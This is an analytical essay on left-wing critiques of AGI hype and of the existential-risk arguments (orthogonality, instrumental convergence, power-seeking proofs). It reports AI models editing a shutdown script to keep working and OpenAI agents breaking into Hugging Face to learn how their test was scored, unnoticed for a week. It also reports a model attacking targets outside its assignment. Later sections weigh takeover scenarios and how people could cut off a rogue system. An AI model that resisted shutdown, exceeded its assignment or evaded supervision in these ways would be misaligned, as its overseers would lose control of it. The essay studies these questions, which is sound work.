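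Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy’s Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, draw on the Marxist literary critic Fredric Jameson. They ask why Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg admire the Culture novels of Iain M. Banks, a socialist who imagined benevolent superintelligences running a society without money. They think hopes for AGI pervade the whole industry and its billionaires express them, but they don't claim that the novels made these men believe in AGI. This differs from O’Sullivan's claim that such talk is a deliberate sleight of hand, because an industry can share a belief that suits it without anyone having planned this.

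### A definition of AGI worth $100 billion

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft is the clearest case of AGI as a commercial idea. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, it received rights to OpenAI's technology that would end if OpenAI achieved AGI. Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes the contract, an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. The contract defines AGI as an autonomous system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", nearly the same words OpenAI had used in its 2018 charter. The definition would have been hard to apply in a dispute, since the two companies could have disagreed about which work to count.

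In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft set a profit threshold for AGI. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits that its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to, about $100 billion in total (quoted in Willison 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the companies had added this threshold to the older definition rather than replacing it, though many people took the report to mean that they had redefined intelligence as profit.

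The profit threshold would be absurd as a definition of intelligence. Alphabet made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising, and nobody calls its advertising business AGI. A system that could do every job might also earn less than $100 billion if rivals sold equally good systems cheaply.

The threshold makes much more sense as a contract term that protected Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor. Without it, OpenAI could have declared AGI whenever that suited OpenAI and cut Microsoft off. The columnist Matt Levine joked in 2023 that OpenAI might pay its investors their capped return, say "bye", and let a benevolent superintelligence end capitalism.

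The two companies then gradually removed AGI from the deal. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, even after AGI. But OpenAI would still stop sharing revenue with Microsoft once the experts verified AGI, so it stood to save money by reaching AGI or persuading the experts that it had.

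In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that these payments would continue until 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) read this as the end of the AGI clause. OpenAI had not declared AGI by then, although it would have gained from doing so.

The case supports the AI Now Institute's complaint that AGI is too vague to argue about, since the companies eventually preferred dates and sums of money. It gives less support to the idea that AGI was only a slogan, because Microsoft probably would not have negotiated over the clause for years if it had been sure that OpenAI could never meet it.

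### Investors and regulators

The best evidence that talk of superintelligence attracts money is the company Safe Superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded it in 2024, and by March 2025 investors valued it at $30 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal article that the AI Now Institute cites. It had no product to sell, though Sutskever's scientific record also attracted investors.

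The claim fits the larger companies less well. O'Sullivan says belief in a last invention explains why Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI. But by October 2025, Microsoft's stake was worth about $135 billion, and OpenAI had agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. A bank with no interest in superintelligence might have made the same investment. Amazon and Google, which spend far more on data centres than OpenAI, hardly mention superintelligence to their shareholders.

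The AI Now Institute also describes a government funding ambitious AI without any talk of AGI, a term coined in 1997. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which failed. The administration hoped for new weapons and feared that Japan would dominate AI.

O'Sullivan adds that since the middle of the last century, forecasters have been promising that human-level AI is about twenty years away. He thinks this date is useful because it is near enough to justify investment and far enough away to postpone accountability. If AI were always forecast to be twenty years away, the predicted date would get a year later every year. But when Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2022, the combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060, and a year later the date was 2047. The researchers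 may be wrong, but their forecast didn't follow the pattern O'Sullivan describes.

Warnings about AGI are a less obvious way to raise money than promises of it, because companies don't usually attract investors by saying that their product might kill everyone. The AI Now Institute argues that such warnings encourage people to use AI by making it look all-powerful, but offers no evidence that fear of AI led anyone to start using a chatbot.

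If warnings helped companies avoid regulation, companies would welcome them and lawmakers would leave the companies alone. A good test is a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to test them for safety and made the developers liable for catastrophic harm. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) cite the bill as an example of the fear of extinction beginning to shape policy, since the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns on this risk, helped draft it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it.

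The warnings led to a law that the largest developers had to fight. O'Sullivan could reply that companies like to talk about danger until someone proposes to act on it. That is plausible for 2024, but less so for 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic asked for binding rules, unless they expected the rules to hurt their rivals more.

O’Sullivan's own example is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board tried to dismiss Altman because it thought he had not been candid. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within days. Most of the directors who had voted against him then left the board. O’Sullivan concludes that the company was never about saving humanity. The episode is good evidence that financial pressure can defeat a board meant to restrain a company. But some of those directors took AI risk very seriously, so people with the beliefs he considers useful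 to capital also obstructed it.

The promise of AGI has not ended all other arguments. In November 2026, American voters backed limits on data centres after years of hearing that AI would solve their problems.

### Does fear of extinction distract people?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested the distraction hypothesis in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, while others read about its present harms, such as biased decisions, or its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then asked participants how much various risks of AI worried them.

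The headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms. Participants also worried much more about present harms than about extinction. With so many participants, Hoes and Gilardi would probably have noticed if the headlines had greatly distracted people from present harms.

The experiments are strong evidence against the idea that one fear simply drives out the other in people's minds, although reading a few headlines is different from following the news for years. They provide little evidence about budgets and laws, because people can worry about two things at once more easily than a parliament can debate them.

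Loi and colleagues point out that Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety research. The four hyperscalers spent that much on buildings and equipment about every four and a half hours in the first nine months of 2026. The sum is still large compared with what most organisations that study biased software can hope to receive. But it was diverted from them only if the foundation would otherwise have funded them. Its other main causes were global health and farm animal welfare, so the money might have gone to those instead.

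O'Sullivan cites President Biden's executive order on AI, which placed its strictest duties on the developers of very large models. He writes as if it were still in force, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. He also cites the European Union's AI Act, most of which concerns present uses such as software that selects job applicants.

Ordinary lobbying explains the Act's later history better than distraction does. The rules for the most powerful general models took effect in August 2025, whereas the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The companies and governments that wanted the delay complained about costs and missing technical standards, not extinction.

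Loi and colleagues also object to the arithmetic of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. Boucher and McAvan quote Bostrom's estimate that there could be 10⁴³ future human lives. An action that reduced the risk of extinction by one part in 10³⁰ would save ten trillion of those lives on average, more than a thousand times today's population. By this arithmetic, the action would outweigh anything a hospital could do, however speculative the numbers were.

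This is a serious objection to longtermism, but people can fear AI without being longtermists. If someone thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone in her lifetime, that implies 400 million expected deaths among the eight billion people alive now. Her estimate may be far too high, but her reason for fearing AI doesn't depend on counting future generations.

### Products that act

Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found some support for the charge that people imagine a person inside the machine. Many of the papers define a dangerous AI by its consciousness or self-awareness, and one predicts that AI will develop motives once it becomes aware of its own mortality. But the review covers journal databases, and the reviewers acknowledge that books, blogs and commentaries dominate this debate.

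A system doesn't need feelings to be dangerous. Portella himself asks what would happen if algorithms took over "without ever waking up". He has a careless, over-automated society in mind, but his worry is close to that of AI-risk researchers, because their argument doesn't require AI to be conscious either.

The word "independent" causes some of the confusion. AI depends on the people who make it, but someone can recognise this and still say that a program acts independently in another sense when it sends messages and runs commands for hours without anyone approving each step.

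### Where the idea came from and why it spread

Some critics write as if Silicon Valley had invented the fear of superintelligence, but the main arguments are much older than the AI boom.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1951 | Alan Turing says in a lecture that we should expect machines to take control eventually |
| 1965 | I. J. Good describes an "intelligence explosion" |
| 2000 | Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founds the Singularity Institute |
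| 2002 | Nick Bostrom publishes an essay on existential risks |
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
| 2015 | Altman, Musk and others found OpenAI |
| 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |

Good was a British statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every such activity could design still better machines. He called the first such machine the last invention we would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it.

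Histories of the idea often go further back, to John von Neumann. O'Sullivan says the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 that von Neumann spoke of machines that improve their own design. But Ulam wrote of a "singularity" in history, which he attributed to accelerating technology in general. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, says von Neumann considered the idea of runaway AI and rejected it.

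O'Sullivan also places Yudkowsky's institute in his account of the 1980s and 1990s, though Yudkowsky was born in 1979. The institute originally aimed to build superintelligence sooner, and Yudkowsky became the best-known critic of that goal only after thinking about what such a system might do. This history fits poorly with the claim that the idea of existential risk from AI was designed to promote an industry.

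The boom therefore can't explain why anyone first made these arguments. A critic could look for an older interest behind them, as O'Sullivan does when he connects them with Cold War strategists at the RAND Corporation. But this would be a different theory, because those strategists weren't selling chatbots.

An idea can still arise for one reason and spread for another. O'Sullivan says that this one spread because effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, gave it money and access to power. Loi and colleagues describe an example of that access, a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy that placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich then became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI. Yet in the plan they published in 2024, the senators most prominently called for at least $32 billion a year for AI research, which people who feared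 AI would be unlikely to ask for first.

The timing suggests that money was not the only cause. Musk gave $10 million for research on AI safety in 2015, but most people heard little about the subject until 2023, after they had tried ChatGPT. The technology gave journalists a reason to consult the organisations that donors had already funded. A researcher could separate these causes by comparing how concern changed after large donations and after the release of much better models.

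### Warnings that cost something

The claim that warnings about AI are marketing does not easily explain why some people give them against their own interests. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern neural networks possible, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticise it, although he expected his refusal to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the requirement. Current employees who call for a slowdown also risk the value of their shares.

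Such people can gain attention or status, and a sincere warning can still be mistaken. Sincerity also doesn't refute Boucher and McAvan, because they describe beliefs that a whole industry holds. But the more someone gives up to issue a warning, the harder it is to explain the warning as a sales pitch.

A warning from someone with a stake in the matter is weaker evidence the more likely he would be to give it even if there were no danger. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI is very dangerous, and then hears an executive warn about it. If the executive would be 80% likely to give the warning if the danger were real and 20% likely if it weren't, the listener's estimate should rise to about 31%. If warnings are good for business, the executive might be 70% likely to give one even if there were no danger, and the estimate should then rise only to about 11%.

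His motive makes his warning almost useless as evidence. But the motive isn't evidence against the danger, so it gives her no reason to go below her initial estimate of 10%. If he also offers an argument, she can check its premises herself, and his salary doesn't affect whether they are true.

Reassurance about AI can also be self-interested. The investor Marc Andreessen, who owns stakes in AI companies, published a manifesto in 2023 that condemned attempts to slow AI down. He would profit if people believed him, so his confidence is weak evidence that AI is safe. Bareis and colleagues count his ties to Vice President JD Vance among the ways the existential-risk agenda reached American policymakers, although both men have argued against putting safety first.

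### El Louadi's evidence a year later

El Louadi goes beyond the question of interests and argues that the evidence is against existential risk. He wrote on 30 November 2025 that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement, strategic awareness or a lethal misalignment that developers couldn't correct. He concedes that data up to 2025 can't rule out a later acceleration.

His claim about self-improvement still holds in its strict form, since no system is known to have kept improving itself without people. But AI now does much more of the work. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to measure it. In an independent test by Kirgis and colleagues, AI agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the researchers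 who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026).

El Louadi also presents a graph in which AI improves smoothly, with no sudden acceleration. He calculated the line by applying a fixed formula to the growth in computing power, so it would have been smooth however the models had performed. Using actual test results, Epoch AI found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best models improved about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Its later figures show a fairly steady pace since then, which is evidence against a runaway process so far.

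As evidence of diminishing returns, he cites yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose almost fivefold. But by 2025 the best models answered about nine in ten questions correctly, so they couldn't have gained another 16 points, and the smaller gains don't necessarily mean that progress slowed. Scores on harder tests, such as FrontierMath, rose sharply in 2026.

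Later events have weakened the claim about strategic awareness more than the others. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI believed it had isolated them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scored. This is hard to reconcile with El Louadi's description of models that defer too much to people, though it doesn't show that the agents wanted power.

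He also writes, without giving a source, that rates of catastrophic failure have fallen by orders of magnitude every year. At least one measured rate has risen. In British government tests, GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The testers had switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards for Astra, so the public version may behave differently.

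El Louadi is right that nobody has observed a lethal misalignment. But people who fear one expect it from systems more capable than any that exist, so they wouldn't expect to have seen it yet. Its absence is good evidence that today's systems can't take control, but much weaker evidence that future systems can't.

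## How left critics answer the technical arguments for AI risk

We can't be sure from observing today's AI systems what much more capable ones would do, so people who fear the more capable ones also rely on general arguments about goals. Some left critics explain why these arguments attract people but don't examine the arguments themselves. Others read them as an accurate description of capitalism, and a few accept them and draw socialist conclusions.

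### What the two theses claim

Bostrom (2012) states the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A system could be far better than people at all three and still use that skill only to calculate more digits of pi.

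He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on any future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, and he may have been right. But the man could still be excellent at planning, for example by scheduling his operations for Tuesdays. So even if there are moral truths that every fully rational being would follow, a machine might plan superbly without being rational in that sense.

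Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and a system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, the thesis is about which systems are possible, so it would be true even if every company built only harmless ones. It does rule out the idea that a machine clever enough to take control must also be wise enough not to want it.

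Instrumental convergence goes further, because it concerns what many systems are likely to do. In a 2008 lecture, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the American computer scientist Omohundro describes a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It has a reason to stop anyone from turning it off, because it can't play chess once it is off. It also has a reason to break into other computers and copy itself onto them. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the paper behind the lecture, he calls such tendencies drives and says they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

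Bostrom's version is more careful. He says certain subgoals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. But an agent gains little from looking for resources if it has no easy way to collect them or if rivals have already taken them. Not everyone has a reason to want better technology, either. Bostrom's example is the Luddite hand-loom weavers, who may have had good reasons to oppose the machines that threatened their trade.

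Omohundro says his argument applies however engineers build the system. This partly answers Pasquinelli's complaint that people who warn of superintelligence never explain which algorithms would produce it, but the argument still requires a system that chooses its actions by how well they serve some goal. Whether a trained neural network does this depends on the network.

### Why "off" is rarely the best outcome

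*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) states part of this argument mathematically. Suppose a robot must end up in the kitchen, in the garden, in the garage or switched off, and then stay in that state. Each state has a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1. Each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so being off is best in only a quarter of cases. In the other three quarters, a robot that maximises its long-run reward will avoid staying off.

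The result doesn't depend on drawing the rewards evenly between 0 and 1. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 7, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways, and "off" gets the highest reward in six of them, or a quarter. Turner and colleagues prove a more general result of this kind by comparing rearrangements of the rewards. They conclude that for most rewards, an agent that maximises its average reward will avoid shutdown if it can.

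Power here means roughly the best reward an agent can reach, averaged over many possible goals. In the example, a robot that is already off averages 0.5, while one that is still on can pick the best of four states and averages 0.8. The gap grows with the number of options.

| End states, including "off" | Chance that "off" is best | Power while on | Power once off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
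| 10 | 10% | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.99 | 0.50 |

However, gaining more power isn't always the best choice. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes a case in which the action that gains more power is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions. To see how this can happen, suppose one road leads to all three towns in a valley, while a second road leads to only two of them but gets there sooner. A traveller in a hurry takes the first road only if her favourite town is the one the second road doesn't reach.

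The theorem leaves much unproved about trained systems. It covers agents that always act optimally in a world with a finite number of states, and real AI systems rarely act optimally. It also counts possible rewards as if they were equally likely, whereas developers choose them. A developer who wants the robot to stay off at the end of the day can pick one of the six arrangements that make "off" the best state, and the other 18 then don't matter. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to choose good rewards, but warn that this may be hard. They also say they don't yet understand when an agent that seeks power would take it from others.

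Even if developers choose a reward well, a system trained on it may not pursue the intended goal in new situations. So the case for danger depends heavily on the premise that developers can't reliably give a very capable system the goals they intend, and neither thesis supplies that premise.

### What tests of real systems have found

In 2025 the American group Palisade Research gave several AI models maths problems and warned them that a script would shut down the computer before they had finished. Some models altered the script so they could continue. Workers Power reports that OpenAI's o3 did this in 79 of 100 trials and takes the result as confirmation that a wish to avoid shutdown can emerge by itself.

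The figure comes from a version of the test in which nobody had told the model to allow the shutdown. When Palisade added that instruction, o3 interfered much less often. Researchers at Google DeepMind then suggested that the models had simply received conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown. When they stated that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped interfering. Palisade later tried clearer instructions too and reported that some models still interfered.

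The DeepMind result is good evidence that the models have no fixed urge to survive. It is weaker evidence against instrumental convergence, because Omohundro's chess robot has no such urge either and avoids shutdown because it has a task to finish. The DeepMind researchers explain the models' behaviour in roughly the same way. Omohundro also said that these tendencies appear unless somebody counteracts them, and here a clear instruction usually did. It is not yet known whether clear instructions will still be enough for systems that work for weeks on tasks nobody can specify completely.

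The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was more serious because it harmed a real company. METR thought OpenAI's agents were mainly trying to find out how their test was scored, rather than steal the answers. Knowing how the scoring works helps with almost any test, so this looks like a convergent subgoal. But the test was about hacking, so breaking into computers was close to what the agents were supposed to practise. The incident is therefore weak evidence about whether an agent with an ordinary office task would do the same. It is better evidence about supervision, since OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, a week after it ended.

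### Explanations that leave the premises alone

Some left-wing writers explain the warnings about AI without asking whether they are true. In *The Gamble*, an essay for the British group Plan C, Krist WM uses Marx's concept of extra surplus value to explain why executives keep building a technology they say could kill everyone. He reports their warnings but doesn't examine the reasons for them. He concludes that people will find security in mutual aid rather than in markets or states.

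Leaving out the premises makes it hard to judge this remedy. Neighbours who share food and money could help people who lose their jobs to AI, but they couldn't stop a system that had copied itself to data centres in several countries. Whether mutual aid is enough depends on which of these dangers is real, and we can't work that out from competition between companies.

*Why We Fear AI* (2025), by Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer, is clearer about its purpose. In the first chapter, *Capital, Will, and Artificial Intelligence*, they say they are writing about why people react to AI as they do, not about AI as such. That is a reasonable subject as long as nobody mistakes the explanation for a refutation. O'Sullivan comes closer to this mistake when he contrasts the actual suffering of warehouse workers with a superintelligence that "remains theoretical". A disaster that hasn't happened yet may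 still be likely, which is why engineers who design a dam have to estimate the chance of a flood.

Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff take very capable AI seriously. According to Khreiche, the third chapter of *Inhuman Power* considers both AGI and superintelligence. But they mainly fear machines that obey their owners, and that fear doesn't depend on either of Bostrom's theses. Refuting the argument for AI risk would therefore not answer their fear, which could also be mistaken even if Bostrom were right.

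### Capital as the real superintelligence

In 2017 two science-fiction writers, Ted Chiang and Charles Stross, compared dangerous AI to capitalism. In an essay for BuzzFeed News, Chiang discussed Elon Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI that improves itself until it covers the world with strawberry fields. Chiang found it odd that such a machine could outwit everyone but never consider whether its plan was a good idea, then noticed that corporations already behave this way. He suggested that technology executives imagine such a machine because it resembles their companies. In a talk at a hackers' conference in Leipzig, Stross described corporations as slow AIs that pursue profit.

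Chiang's first thought implies that real intelligence includes the ability to question one's goals, which is an objection to the orthogonality thesis. But his own comparison undermines this objection. A tobacco company employs thousands of people who can ask whether selling cigarettes is a good idea, yet it still sells cigarettes because they are profitable. If capital is a capable process with a goal that few people would choose, it illustrates the orthogonality thesis.

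Companies illustrate instrumental convergence too. A bank and an oil company sell different things, but both try to survive, raise money and weaken rules that limit them. Steinhoff's description of capital as an algorithm with one narrow goal fits this pattern. A Marxist who finds that description convincing has less reason than most people to dismiss Bostrom's argument as fantasy.

The comparison is imperfect, because companies are made of people. Employees can leak documents or go on strike, and some refuse orders they find disgusting. Courts can question the directors and break up the firm. Capital's dependence on so many people with other goals may make it less dangerous. An AI system that carried out its own plans would lack these restraints, so the comparison is a reason to worry more about such a system.

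The journalist Garrison Lovely reached a similar conclusion after writing a cover story on AI for Jacobin. In his newsletter, Obsolete, he says that when left-wing friends tell him capitalism is the real misaligned superintelligence, "it's not exactly reassuring". They could still argue that people should deal with capitalism first because it is already doing harm, but that is a claim about priorities and depends on how soon dangerous AI could arrive.

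### Is intelligence a social product?

Another reply is that intelligence is not a quantity inside a single machine. Pasquinelli traces it to the way people work together. Chiang made a related argument in The New Yorker in 2021, where he doubted that a computer could keep making itself smarter. He observed that no human genius has done so. Humanity as a whole has become better at solving problems because many people invented tools such as writing and calculus and passed them on.

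This is a good argument against the idea of a lone machine that suddenly becomes superintelligent, but it is weaker against the orthogonality thesis, which doesn't require one number that measures intelligence. The thesis only requires that a system can plan well in the areas that matter, such as hacking, business and persuasion, and people can have these skills while pursuing terrible goals. A social origin also doesn't keep intelligence tied to one person or company. If cooperation makes people intelligent, it may do the same for AI. OpenAI's 1,200 agents shared what they learned, and companies can run far more copies than that.

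A better version of the objection is that language models learn their skills from human writing, so they may learn human values along with them. Bostrom allows for something similar when he says that a digital copy of a human brain might inherit the person's motives. If models do learn human values this way, very intelligent systems with alien goals would still be possible, but companies would rarely build them by training models on what people write.

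This argument deserves more attention than it gets, and the helpfulness of today's chatbots supports it. But human writing also contains fraud and cruelty, and a model that can describe kindness well can also imitate a kind person to deceive someone. Companies then train models further by rewarding them for finishing tasks, which may weaken whatever the models picked up from human writing. Researchers could test this by checking whether models trained on the same text break rules more often as this further training continues.

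### Socialists who accept the argument

Yudkowsky and Soares make the most forceful recent case for the premise missing from the two theses. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they say that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can read its goals from those numbers. They say a system "wants" something only in the sense that a chess program wants to win. They compare training to evolution, which favoured people who survived and reproduced, yet people now crave ice cream and other foods that do them no good. Training a system to be helpful, they argue, could likewise produce one with strange goals that were merely compatible with being helpful during training.

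Workers Power accepts this and adds that alignment, which means giving AI the goals people intend, is impossible as long as capitalists and the profit motive control AI. It proposes that unions and the left hold an inquiry into AI with campaigners such as Yudkowsky's institute, and it wants workers to open the companies' books.

A workers' government could give researchers more time and make companies share what they know about failures. But if it trained the same model in the same way, it wouldn't understand the model's billions of numbers any better. The claim that profit is the obstacle also conflicts with Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, which Workers Power finds compelling, because they blame the training method. Workers Power itself says people might solve the problem by crafting models instead of growing them. But nobody knows how to craft one as capable as today's models, under any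 form of ownership.

The Communist Party of Australia (Marxist-Leninist) published a less united response. In a review from March 2026, a member who signs himself Duncan B summarises the book and says that no country will want to be left behind, so he doesn't expect the treaty it calls for. His co-author, Alex M, thinks Yudkowsky and Soares argue badly. He borrows his objections from Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism:

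- Evolution wasn't trying to produce creatures that would keep the same aims in unfamiliar surroundings, whereas AI developers can train and test for this.
- Yudkowsky and Soares assume that AI will make a sudden leap in ability, but progress could be fast and still give people time to adjust.
- A system that sometimes fails to do what its user intended is very different from one that tries to disempower humanity.

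These objections are serious, and they are reasons to be less confident in the book's premise, not just to criticise its style. Yet the review ends with the claim that "the only solution remains socialist revolution". Ordinary testing and regulation might be enough to deal with superintelligence if MacAskill's objections are right, and even if they are wrong, a revolution wouldn't by itself make the technology controllable. The party also has reasons to want a revolution that don't depend on the book, such as job losses and war.

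Kraus (2025), who writes from outside the left, reaches a more cautious verdict in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. He asks how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would succeed in taking over, and what will happen before anyone builds one. On the difficulty of alignment, he points out that evolution, unlike AI training, had no engineers who could pause it and check the results. Researchers may also be able to use today's models to make the next ones safer. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a method can work on every system too weak to kill people and then fail on the first one strong enough to do so. Kraus doesn't think they have shown that the change would be so abrupt, but he considers even a small chance of extinction too high.

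In his summary, Lovely complains that socialists are giving up their influence by not thinking seriously about future systems, but he doesn't argue for a revolution. He thinks people worried about extinction and people worried about present harms should both oppose those who want to make AI as profitable as possible. This alliance is easier to defend than Workers Power's claim about alignment, because it doesn't require believing that public ownership would solve a technical problem.

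### How long could people cut it off?

Bostrom's two theses concern goals and reasons, but a system with a reason to resist people may not be able to do so. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales makes a related distinction. He assumes that AI systems will gain a great deal of power and asks whether people would then lose theirs. They wouldn't necessarily, just as a country can grow rich without impoverishing its neighbours.

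In *Superintelligence*, an anarchist's review of Bostrom's book of the same name, Gillis (2018) takes the danger seriously but notes that it depends on computing and the infrastructure behind it surviving. Given the physical dependence that Crawford describes, a system that needs power station workers has a good reason to keep them alive and at work. According to Workers Power, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would need people only while they ran the infrastructure, and would try to end this dependence as soon as possible.

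This dependence protects people more when a break in supply takes effect quickly. A data centre that loses its grid connection usually has fuel for a day or two of backup power, so people who control the electricity and the fuel can stop it quickly if they know which data centre to stop. Cutting off the supply of new chips would take much longer to have an effect. If a tenth of a system's remaining chips failed each year, it would still have 59% of its original chips after five years and 35% after ten. Stopping the mines would take even longer to have an effect, because factories hold stocks of metal.

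Disrupting the supply chain is therefore a poor way to stop an AI system in an emergency, although the system's dependence on that chain would make it hard for it to survive without people for decades. Cutting the electricity is faster, but people first have to notice the danger and agree to act. In July 2026 OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time, because it owned or rented the computers they were running on, but it didn't know for a week that they had attacked anyone.

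### A materialist objection that grants the premises

A materialist could accept that intelligent systems with alien goals are possible, and that most goals would give such a system a reason to gain power. She could then point out that companies don't pick goals at random, because they sell AI to customers who want a product that follows instructions and stops when told to. A model that fought its owner would be a bad commodity, so the market and the courts favour models that don't. In the robot example, companies have a financial reason to look for the six of the 24 arrangements that make "off" the best state.

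She could add that nobody holds power just by being clever. In Marx's account, an employer has power because the law protects his property and workers need wages. An AI system would likewise need passwords, money and people to carry out its instructions. Only institutions can provide these, so the danger depends on what companies and governments let it do. Bareis and colleagues found that the literature on existential risk rarely considers infrastructure, corporate power or politics, although they regard these as prerequisites for any future with AI.

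Suppose a harmful plan has five steps, and each needs the help of a different employee who would refuse half the time. The plan would then succeed in only one case in 32, or about 3%. Most stories about a rogue AI leave out these refusals. Even if both of Bostrom's theses are true, the objection gives a reason to think a takeover is much less likely than Yudkowsky and Soares believe. Kraus similarly argues that better laboratory security, and cheap AI models that watch other models for signs of malice, could block many of the steps in their story.

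Marxists should recognise a weakness in the first half of this objection. Customers pay for what they can observe, and they can't observe a model's goals, so the market favours models that seem obedient when somebody checks them. It also favours agents that work for a long time without asking permission, because companies have to pay people to supervise them.

The second half depends on how much people still do. If software takes over four of the five steps, the plan needs only one employee's help, and its chance of success rises from 3% to 50%. A company might automate those steps for ordinary commercial reasons, without any AI system having sought power. Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff expect this future, in which capital needs fewer and fewer people. If they are right, the refusals that now protect people will gradually disappear. If Pasquinelli is right that AI will always need living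 labour, some refusals will remain, but it will still matter whether the remaining workers can see what a system is doing and have the authority to stop it.
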